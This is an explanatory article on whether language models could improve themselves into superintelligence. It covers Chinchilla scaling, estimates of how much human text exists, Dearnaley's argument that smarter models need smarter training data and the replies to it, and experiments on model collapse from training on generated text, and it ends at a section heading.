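# Whether language models can improve themselves into superintelligence, and how far training data limits them

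## Training data, synthetic data and the idea of a fast takeoff

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. LLMs run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they now also write software and prove theorems. Most of their knowledge comes from human writing. If an AI can help build a better AI, and that one can do the same, the process might lead from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect this to take months or a few years call it a fast takeoff, or FOOM. One objection, which Roger Dearnaley set out in 2023, is that a smarter model needs smarter training data than humans have ever written. Whether the objection holds depends on what the data does in training, how much of it exists, and what a model could put in its place.

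### How a language model learns

Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then measures the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats the process on more text. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given an exam question, it may answer, or it may add a second question, because exam papers often list one question after another.

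A base model is trained to predict what the author wrote, including any mistakes. If most people who attempt a certain proof go wrong at the fourth line, the model lowers its loss by predicting that error.

Developers then train the base model further in two ways. In training by examples, they collect prompts with good answers, often from paid experts, and continue next-token training on those. In training by reward, usually called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, each answer is scored, and the training program makes the tokens of the high-scoring answers more probable and those of the others less probable. The scores may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an output is right, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests.

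These methods differ in where the text comes from. In training by examples, the model learns to imitate somebody else's answers. When it is trained by reward, it writes the answers itself and only the score has to come from elsewhere. A good answer that no person has written can therefore still shape the next version of the model, provided the model produces it and the scorer gives it a high score.

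Synthetic data is text that a model produces for training, and reward training uses large amounts of it. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites an estimate that in training DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable material led to trillions of generated tokens. Developers also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another model or of a slower, stronger process.

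### What a model costs in text and computing

Until 2022 developers spent their growing budgets mainly on larger networks. Under the scaling rules then in use, a tenfold increase in computing called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, on the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became known as the Chinchilla rule.

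Behind the rule stands a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, the loss L is roughly

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully foresee what a person will write. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the text grows. A developer who adds parameters without adding text leaves the third term exactly where it was, which is the sense in which data can limit a model however much computing power is available.

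Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, run the network forward, and the other four run backward through it to work out how to adjust the parameters. Generating text needs only the forward run, so it takes about 2. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, operations. Generating a text as long as its training set would take a third of that. This estimate excludes discarded drafts and any long reasoning before the final answer, either of which can multiply the total many times.

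If a model is trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, the computation required grows with the square of the model's size. A hundred times as much computation is therefore enough to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text.

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 on newer web datasets. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that commercial developers usually exceed the Chinchilla ratio, because they also pay to run the model afterwards, and a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less. This practice, called overtraining, requires more text than the rule implies.

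### How much human text there is

Epoch AI has published the best-known estimates of the supply of training text, and has revised them more than once. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The June 2024 update, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues), put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that the largest training runs would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Its central date was 2028 if developers followed the Chinchilla ratio, and 2027 if they overtrained fivefold.

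Two findings had changed the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections of books and papers do, and are far more plentiful. Models can also be trained on the same text several times without much harm.

In the rewritten version of their paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that Google's index, some 250 billion pages, holds about 510 trillion raw tokens. They keep 10% to 40% of this after removing duplicates and poor text, then multiply by up to five because models can train on the same text more than once. They also found that training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and at that growth rate a dataset of this size would pass 300 trillion in three to four years, which fits the central date. Paying people to write more would hardly help, because ten million full-time typists would add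 about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI is a little more pessimistic about public text, which it says developers could plausibly exhaust before 2027. It still expects synthetic data, images, audio and video to help provide enough data overall for scaling to continue to 2030. It is hard to tell from outside how close the leading developers are to the limit, because several of them do not disclose the size of their datasets.

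Progress could continue for a while after developers reached the limit. They could keep enlarging their models with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would yield the equivalent of up to a further hundredfold increase in computing balanced between model size and data before the gains level off.

### What a second reading adds

Developers can also show a model the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, compared repeated with fresh text in some 400 training runs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Beyond that the value of a repeat decays. They express it as a quantity of effective data:

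D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and an unlimited number is worth no more than 16 times as much.

Newer measurements put a lower value on repeated text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a token on its second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, but that the average repeat falls to half the value of fresh text after four to ten passes, with the higher figure for models trained on a lot of text per parameter. It also found that too much repetition does harm, which the formula above cannot express. In about a quarter of the repeated runs where a comparison was possible, the model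 ended up worse than one trained on the same text once. The models tested had at most about 2 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to the largest systems.

Better training methods can get more from a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with only 200 million tokens and no limit on computing. They raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages rote memorising, to 30 times the usual setting, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They extrapolate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well. This is a large saving for two fairly simple changes, although the experiments were at a tiny scale.

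Repetition and better methods can let a model learn several times more from the same training data. They help it absorb what the data contains or implies, but they can't supply a fact that nobody recorded and nobody could work out from the rest.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

A count of tokens therefore measures only part of the problem. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might accelerate its own development, separates three ways in which data can run short. Quantity is lacking when a developer has some of the right kind of text, such as encyclopedia articles, but not enough of it. Quality is lacking when the data shows the right skill at too low a level; a developer with plenty of student mathematics may need step-by-step solutions from experts. Coverage is lacking when the data does not show the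 skill at all. For example, the web holds little about how to operate the machines in a particular factory, and another trillion tokens of ordinary web text would not change that.

Epoch AI's estimates are of the quantity of text, with an adjustment for the worst of it, but the argument about superintelligence depends mainly on quality. A model can generate as much text as its owner will pay for, so quantity alone is unlikely to stop it from improving. It is much less clear whether that text can be better than anything the model learned from.

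### Two routes to self-improvement

The idea that AI might improve itself is older than language models. In his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good's premise is incomplete for a machine that gets its abilities from training data, because its successor needs data to learn from as well as a good design.

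A language model might fill that gap in two ways. The first is to write training data for its successor. The model produces solutions, explanations or new problems, and developers train the next model on them. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of such methods, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that the process run without continuing human correction and that each round build on the one before. They allow outside help from verifiers or teacher models. This help matters because a model that trains on its own unfiltered output has no evident source of new ability, and over several generations it can lose variety and accuracy, a failure known as model collapse.

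The other way is for the model to research better training methods. It might find an improvement like the one Kim and colleagues found, or a much larger one, so that the next model learns more from the same text. This research would aim to improve sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Humans become competent after reading a tiny fraction of what a language model reads, so there seems to be plenty of room for improvement. If AIs drove accelerating progress in this way with little growth in computing hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Davidson expects data shortages to slow such an explosion but not to stop it.

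A model could improve its successor by generating training data for it or by finding ways to learn more from existing data. These routes can overlap, since a model doing AI research may well invent a better way to generate data. But the objection that training data limits self-improvement applies directly to the first route and only indirectly to the second.

Evidence on the first route has to come from cases in which somebody trained a model on generated data and measured the result. A model can improve a great deal this way and still be less capable than whoever or whatever produced the data, so the first test is whether the training made it more capable than they were. The source of the gain also matters, because a gain that came from a proof checker may not carry over to work that nothing can check.

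## Dearnaley's argument that a smarter model needs smarter training data

In November 2023 Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, published *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* on LessWrong, an AI and rationality forum. He accepts that language models could reach human level and go some way beyond it. After that he expects each step to take longer than the one before, because a smarter model would have to learn from an enormous amount of text that only its predecessor could write.

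### What a model of human writers can do

A base model learns to continue a text as its writer would have, so Dearnaley treats it as a simulator of writers. The size of the network limits how clever a writer it can simulate, because the computation behind each token has to fit into one run through the network. But a large network can still simulate less clever writers, so a huge model given a mediocre student's work will continue it as a mediocre student would, and very accurately.

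Dearnaley imagines a network large enough to simulate a person with an IQ of 1000. He admits that such a number may be meaningless, and defines it by how much more computation this would take than simulating an average person. Even after training on the whole internet, this model would never write like somebody with an IQ of 1000, because no such person has ever written anything.

Dearnaley allows one partial exception to this argument. Encyclopedia articles and scientific papers often take several people months of drafting, editing and argument. A large enough model would learn to produce such text in a single pass, which no person can do. He thinks this might help in the early stages of a takeoff but expects the benefit to level off.

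### How far a model can extrapolate

Developers can prompt or train a model to write like its cleverest sources, and then to extrapolate beyond them. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 160 is four standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. Dearnaley assumes that the internet holds a little text from people at that level and almost none from anyone above it. He guesses that a model could probably extrapolate to 180, maybe to 200 and perhaps to 220, and he allows 240 to be generous.

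He stops there because some effects of higher intelligence are much harder to predict than others. It is easy to predict that a smarter mind will solve the same problems faster, make fewer slips and know more words. It is harder to predict how it will solve problems that a weaker mind never could, or what happens when several such new abilities combine. The effect of growing up among equals, with teachers, colleagues and a scientific literature at the same level, is the hardest to predict. Dearnaley thinks the effects that are harder to predict matter most. He compares the problem to films about geniuses, in which the supposed genius makes mistakes that a bright viewer sees coming.

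None of these IQ figures is based on a measurement. But the argument depends only on extrapolation failing at some point short of superintelligence, not on the exact number.

### A second internet

Dearnaley thinks the only way to continue from that point is for the model to simulate people with an IQ of 240 and, in doing so, write a new training set at least as large as the internet. Developers would then train a model on it from scratch.

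He assumes that simulating an IQ of 240 takes at least 2.4 times as many parameters as simulating an IQ of 100. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 2.4 times the parameters needs 2.4 times the text. Each token also costs 2.4 times as much to generate, because it has to pass through a network 2.4 times as large. The total is

2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76

times the cost of generating the original internet with a model that simulates average people. In general, a k-fold rise in intelligence multiplies the cost by k². Going from 240 to 1000 is a further factor of about 4.2, so the text for that step would cost about 17 times as much again.

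The real cost might be higher. Developers got the first internet almost free because people had already written it. Some of the new text would also have to report scientific experiments, which somebody would have to carry out.

Dearnaley is not convinced by the suggestion, which OpenAI's head Sam Altman made in an interview, that a smarter system might need less text. He argues that even if a model simulates a brilliant reasoner, the training program does the learning, and it works the same way whomever the model is simulating. People do learn language from far fewer words than a model does, but he says that evolution has given them specialised brains to start with, and that a person learns to be one individual, while a model learns to imitate everyone who wrote its training text.

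### How quickly the generations would follow

Smarter AIs could also build more powerful computers, which might offset the growing amount of computation that training data requires. Dearnaley assumes that in the long run a generation k times smarter than the last has k times as much computing power. Its training set requires k² times as much computation, so each generation takes k times as long as the last.

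His assumptions lead to a more general result, which he does not work out himself. Suppose that each generation is k times as capable as the one before, that the cost of the next training set grows by k^a, and that computing power grows by k^b. Each generation then takes r = k^(a−b) times as long as its predecessor. If the first takes a time T, the first n together take

t = T(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

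When a is smaller than b, r is below 1 and this sum stays below T/(1 − r) however many generations it includes, so capability would grow without limit in a finite time, which is the mathematical form of FOOM. When a equals b, every generation takes equally long and capability grows exponentially. When a is larger than b, the last generations take up most of the time, and t grows roughly in proportion to k^(n(a−b)). Capability after n generations is k^n, so it grows in proportion to t^(1/(a−b)).

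The table shows what this means if capability doubles with each generation and the first doubling takes a year.

| a − b | Years per generation | Capability after 15 years, starting from 1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 … | no limit, reached after 3.4 years | finite-time explosion |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | about 33,000 | exponential |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | 16 | linear |
| 2 | 1, 4, 16, 64 … | between 4 and 8 | square root of time |

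Dearnaley's own values are a = 2 and b = 1, which give linear growth. This is far slower than an explosion, but capability keeps rising and can still rise quickly. In the example, it reaches ten times its starting level after about nine years, which on Dearnaley's scale is the difference between an average person and an IQ of 1000. If the first doubling took a month, the same rise would take nine months. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends as much on the length of the first generation as on the exponents, which determine the shape of the curve.

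The choice of b is also weak, as Dearnaley acknowledges: he admits to "cherry-picking the exponent" to get an interesting result and points out the word "May" in his title. He expects computing power to grow much faster than this at first, so the k² would hardly matter and progress would accelerate. The slowdown would begin near physical limits, once each atom of a computer does as much work as it can and the speed of light restricts how fast its parts can communicate. More computing power would then require turning more of the planet into computers and power stations. An argument about those late stages gives little reason to rule out a burst of rapid progress soon after AI reaches human level, although Dearnaley suggests that fears of a FOOM within months or a few years would be mistaken if he is right.

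He expects other kinds of AI to face the same difficulty, because any smarter system would need more computing to run and a larger body of knowledge, developed by minds at its own level, to learn from. He guesses that the total resources needed would rise as intelligence to a power between 2 and 3. With b = 1, an exponent of 3 would make intelligence grow with the square root of time. But he notes that quantum computers might lower the exponent just enough to make an intelligence explosion possible again.

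### What the numbers measure

IQ is a poor basis for a calculation with ratios. A score ranks a person among other people, so someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than average. On the normal curve, an IQ of 240 would occur once in about 2 × 10²⁰ people, and psychologists already distrust scores far above 160. The claim that such a mind would need 2.4 times the parameters is purely an assumption, and Dearnaley suspects that it would need more. If the factor were 2.4², the amount of text and the compute per token would each rise 5.76-fold, and the total compute would rise about 33-fold.

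Part of the general result still holds despite this objection. Stretching or compressing the scale of capability multiplies a and b by the same factor, so it cannot change which is larger. It does change the shape of the curve on the slow side of the a = b boundary. Growth that is linear on one scale may follow the square root of time on another, so the linear growth in Dearnaley's case means little on its own.

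The Chinchilla rule cannot predict how much more intelligent a larger model would be, because it relates parameters and text to loss, and no formula relates loss to intelligence. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the rule's constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, these give a loss of about 1.94. With 2.4 times the parameters and 2.4 times the text, the loss falls to about 1.88. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the larger model would be slightly or much more intelligent. The constants also come from human-written text and might be different for text by much smarter writers.

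The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not a requirement either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who is short of text can train the same model on less of it and accept a higher loss. The ratio may also fall as text improves. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, cites a finding that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Dearnaley assumes the reverse, reasoning that smarter behaviour is more complex and takes more text to specify. If the text improved and the ratio fell with each generation, *a* would be smaller than 2.

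### What it costs to write a training set

A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule pays k² times as much to train a model k times as large, even when the text is free, so the k² in Dearnaley's calculation is not specific to generated text. Generating the text adds to this cost, and the argument depends heavily on how much it adds.

A developer with enough computing power to train a model could probably generate its training data too. Generation takes 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes 6, so using a model of the same size to write the training set adds about a third to the computation, provided every token is worth keeping. In one projection, Hoffmann and colleagues pair a model of 10 trillion parameters with 292 trillion tokens, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text. Training it would take about 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations. A model 2.4 times as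 large, trained on 2.4 times as much text, would take about 10²⁹. Generating that text would add 3.4 × 10²⁸ operations with a model of the larger size, or 1.4 × 10²⁸ with the older, smaller one.

Generating the training data takes far more compute if the model has to reason at length or discard most of its work. If it writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, and only one answer in a hundred is good enough to keep, it generates 1,100 tokens for each token that enters the training set. This takes about 2,200 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on that token, so generating the text takes more than 360 times as much compute as training on it.

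Such waste can multiply the compute needed for every generation by the same factor, which leaves the exponent a unchanged. But if each generation needs more reasoning per token than the last, a rises above 2. This difference also matters for automated AI research.

A model may also write better training data if it reasons at length first, a possibility that Dearnaley's calculation leaves out. A commenter on his post compared a model's immediate output to a person's first thought. People improve on their first thoughts by questioning them, and a model could do the same before writing for its successor.

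### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Some critics reject the argument's premise that a model trained on human text can only be as clever as the people who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, had raised this objection seven months before Dearnaley's post. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), he argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

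Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reads the product first, so to predict what follows it has to find the factors, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a paper only have to record what they measured, but a model that predicts the results section has to work out how the experiment would end. Since better predictions always lower the loss, training keeps rewarding improvement well after a model matches the writer.

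Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. It is easier to predict which mistake someone will make if you understand the problem better than they do. An actress can play a careless character convincingly without being careless herself.

One of Dearnaley's commenters used this argument against him. Text depends on what people experience as well as how they think, so predicting next year's social media posts accurately would take a superhuman understanding of politics and economics. The commenter suggested that developers might draw out such knowledge by having the model predict its own writing instead of a person's. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, borrows a simpler example from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors record the symptoms of a new disease they don't understand. A model that learns to predict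 those records well enough has to develop something like a theory of the disease.

Models do now predict text better than people. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reviewed research that compares models' predictions with the time people take to read each word. In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched human readers more closely. From around 2022 this reversed, because the newer models could predict words that surprised people. Oh and Linzen attribute the advantage mainly to memory and the amount of training data. By the age of 12, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words, while a modern training set contains trillions. A model is also more likely than a person to remember that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and it can recall a name from thousands of words earlier. These abilities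 are superhuman, but they are far from being able to work out the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

Training may also reward an ability a model never acquires. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky himself did not expect a language model to factor large numbers. A model with limited capacity is likely to learn whatever reduces its loss most for the capacity it takes up, and factoring helps predict few web pages.

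Dearnaley accepts part of Yudkowsky's case, since he describes a large model as superhuman at simulating ordinary people. Whether anyone can extract what the model has learned is a harder question, and the answer probably depends on the text it predicts. A medical record describes what happened to a patient, so a doctor can use a model that predicts such records well to forecast what will happen to the next patient. But an essay records how a person reasoned, and the best prediction of that is more human reasoning, including the flaws.

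Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* (2025) that developers train newer models by reward as well as by prediction. Human text is therefore not a strict limit on a model's ability, but prediction alone does not guarantee that a model will get far above human level.

### Narrow experts and faster researchers

Another commenter doubted that a model needs to read a cleverer version of the whole internet to improve. People who cannot recognise faces do not have lower IQs, which suggests that some skills are fairly separate from general intelligence. Developers could write training data for one such skill, such as reasoning about probabilities, and take a model far beyond the usual human level in it.

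Dearnaley replied that small datasets can bring out abilities a model already has, or add narrow new ones, but that making it much smarter overall seems to take about as much data as its original training. He described this as a widespread observation rather than a proven fact.

One commenter suggested that general ability might still come from narrow systems. A human-level AI could build systems that are each superhuman in one field, then train a general model on their output, so no generally superintelligent writer would be needed. The commenter gave formal proofs as an important example. With data from a superhuman proof system, a language model might learn to understand textbooks and papers that it could not have worked out alone, and then build on them. Dearnaley agreed that narrow superintelligence is a much easier problem. He also conceded that his argument fails if a limited level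 of general intelligence, together with a fairly small set of narrow superhuman abilities, is enough to sustain progress the whole way.

Faster research might also reduce the need for data. One commenter asked readers to imagine smart, immortal people who think 10,000 times faster than humans, copy themselves at will and share everything they learn. Even if they were no cleverer than today's researchers, they might discover in months the AI designs that people would otherwise find decades later. If they found a training method with something like human sample efficiency, the next model might not need a second internet, and the k² calculation would no longer apply to it.

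Dearnaley agreed that cheap, fast AI at human level could transform the world, but he asked whether progress would keep accelerating indefinitely. Additional copies eventually run out of resources, and the distance between atoms limits how fast any copy can run. He also assumed, while noting that this was untested, that human technology without AI would eventually advance very slowly once it reached a level set by human intelligence.

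This reply works better for the distant future than for the first few years. A fast takeoff does not require endless acceleration, and AI could go from human level to well beyond it long before reaching the physical limits Dearnaley describes. Whether speed alone would be enough depends on how much learning methods can improve and how much of the search for better ones has to wait for large experiments.

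### Work that a machine can check

Dearnaley later added a postscript, prompted partly by the comments and partly by speculation about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI system. He exempted from his argument fields in which a verifier can judge an answer quickly, reliably and at reasonable cost. His examples were mathematics, physical actions in simulated environments and perhaps programming. He wrote that generated data might quickly raise a model's performance in such fields to "far superhuman levels".

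The exemption removes a central assumption of the original argument, that text of a certain quality has to come from a writer who can produce it dependably. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs a thousand attempts on average. The verifier rejects the failures and the next model learns only from the success, so the developer can use more computing power instead of a smarter writer. More attempts don't help with a problem that the model has no chance of solving, but the next model may be able to solve some of those problems after learning from rare successes.

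Dearnaley suspected that this could not work across enough different tasks to produce general intelligence, or even all the scientific and technical skills needed for FOOM. He expected slower progress in science than in mathematics, because it takes much longer to find out whether a piece of scientific research is correct and valuable. He thought that AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1000 might arrive long before AI scientists of the same standard. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are a test of his forecast for mathematics.

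## Language models trained on their own text

The simplest way for a model to train its successor is to write a large amount of text, which nobody checks or adds to, and have the successor learn to predict it. The mathematics and most experiments suggest that this does not make the successor smarter. If it did, a developer could turn computing power into intelligence without any further data, and Dearnaley's objection would fail. A model can, however, learn more from a small collection of documents by first rewriting them in its own words.

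### Why a perfect imitator doesn't improve

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, analyses this loop using the same loss that developers use to train base models. Let Q(x) be the probability that the old model writes a text x, and R(x) the probability that its successor gives to the same text. The successor's average loss on the old model's writing is

−Σ Q(x) log R(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

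The first term, H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x), is the entropy of the old model's writing, which measures how unpredictable that writing is. Training the successor can't change this term. The second term, KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/R(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the old model's. It is never negative and is zero only when R = Q, so the successor with the lowest possible loss is an exact copy of the old model.

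Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. A successor with the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A better successor, which answers correctly 90% of the time, has a higher loss of 0.98, because it assigns a probability of only 10% to the wrong answer, which makes up 40% of its training text. Training would therefore push it back towards 60%.

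Zenil reaches the same conclusion from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The calculation above applies to text that the old model samples at its own probabilities. A developer can change the outcome by favouring the model's most probable answers when sampling, or by discarding some of the text.

### How variety disappears

A language model trained on an earlier model's text learns from a finite sample, which contains less variety than the earlier model can produce. It can therefore be worse than the earlier model, unlike an exact copy.

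One measure of variety is the probability D that two randomly chosen texts differ. Suppose the old model writes N texts and the successor reproduces their frequencies exactly. Now let the successor write two texts. With probability 1/N, both copy the same item in the sample, so they are identical. Otherwise they copy two items that the old model wrote independently, and these differ with probability D. The expected variety after one round is therefore

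D′ = (1 − 1/N) × D

Suppose a model uses ten phrases equally often, so its variety D is 0.9, and each generation learns from 20 samples of the previous generation's output. Each phrase has a 12% chance of not appearing in the first 20 samples, so on average about one of the ten disappears in the first round, and later generations cannot recover it. Expected variety falls to 0.86 after one round, 0.54 after ten and 0.07 after fifty.

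In the end one phrase remains. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the chance that a particular item is the one that remains equals its share of the original distribution. The model that was right 60% of the time would therefore end up always giving the same answer, which would have a 60% chance of being right, so average accuracy would stay the same.

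With realistic amounts of data, this happens extremely slowly to common items. If each generation learned from a billion samples, variety would take almost 700 million rounds to halve. Rare items are much more vulnerable. An item with a probability of one in a billion has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. The formula also assumes that each new model can only repeat what it has seen. Real networks generalise, so they can write sentences that were not in the sample, but they also add errors. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of these errors besides finite sampling: a network may be unable to represent the distribution it is learning, and training may fail to find the best fit even when one exists.

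### How much outside text is enough

Developers can counter these errors by mixing in text from outside the loop. Let P be the distribution of that outside text and α_t its share of the training data in round t. If samples are unlimited and the network can fit any mixture exactly, then

Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the outside text by 1 − α_t. After n rounds, the fraction of the gap that remains is (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)…(1 − α_{n−1}). If every share α_t is below 1, this product goes to zero exactly when the shares add up to infinity.

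Outside text can therefore still correct the model as its share of the training data shrinks towards zero, provided the share does not shrink too quickly. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining gap after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of the original. It is 10% after nine rounds and 1% after 99, when outside text makes up a hundredth of the training data. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum of the shares is finite and the gap never falls below half its original size.

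Zenil is more pessimistic, calling training on self-generated data "a pathway to self-destruction" and arguing that a model must collapse if the share of outside data approaches zero. This is too strong as a general rule, because the model in the calculation still converges on P when the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which approach zero.

That calculation leaves out sampling error, which is central to Zenil's argument. If every round adds a new error of the same size while the outside share keeps shrinking, the errors can build up faster than the outside text corrects them. A limit that matters more for superintelligence is that the model converges only to P. If P is ordinary human writing, the outside text keeps the model close to it. Zenil treats systems with a fixed external test, such as the rules of a game, as a separate case because the signal that improves the model does not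 come from its own distribution.

### The first collapse experiments

Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse" and divided the process into two stages. In the early stage, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning rare words, facts and styles. In the late stage, its output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. First they trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The researchers then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens following each block, and trained the next generation of the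 model on the text it wrote. They repeated the process for nine generations.

Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original articles. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the originals, performance declined only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

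The design made collapse more likely than in commercial training. The model was tiny, and it generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so reduces variety in every round. The researchers also threw away most or all of the real text each time, which no developer has a reason to do.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether discarding the old data caused the damage. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or the new stories plus all the earlier ones.

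With replacement, the loss on real test stories rose round after round for every model they tried. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. A larger dataset could explain part of this difference, so they also trained models on entirely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which means that the original stories were doing some of the work. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these "real" stories, so even the original data came from a model, but from one far more capable than those in the experiment.)

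A simple case shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship, or its equivalent with many inputs, to noisy data that the previous generation produced. Let c be the squared error of the first model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare an earlier result for replacement with their own for accumulation:

replacement: error = c × n

accumulation: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

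With replacement, each round adds the same amount of noise. With accumulation, the noise from round i is diluted in a dataset i times the original size, so it shifts the fitted line by only 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, however many rounds follow. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends these results beyond averages, showing that in this model replacement leads to collapse with probability one and accumulation avoids it with probability one.

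*Collapse or Thrive* later compared the two methods in three settings, including further training of language models, and also found that accumulation kept models stable, even as the proportion of real data approached zero. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

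Accumulation makes collapse a much weaker objection to synthetic data, because developers can keep their human text. But it does not make self-training a source of intelligence. In the straight-line case, every later model is slightly worse than the first, and accumulation only limits how much worse they get.

### Three rounds with a capable model

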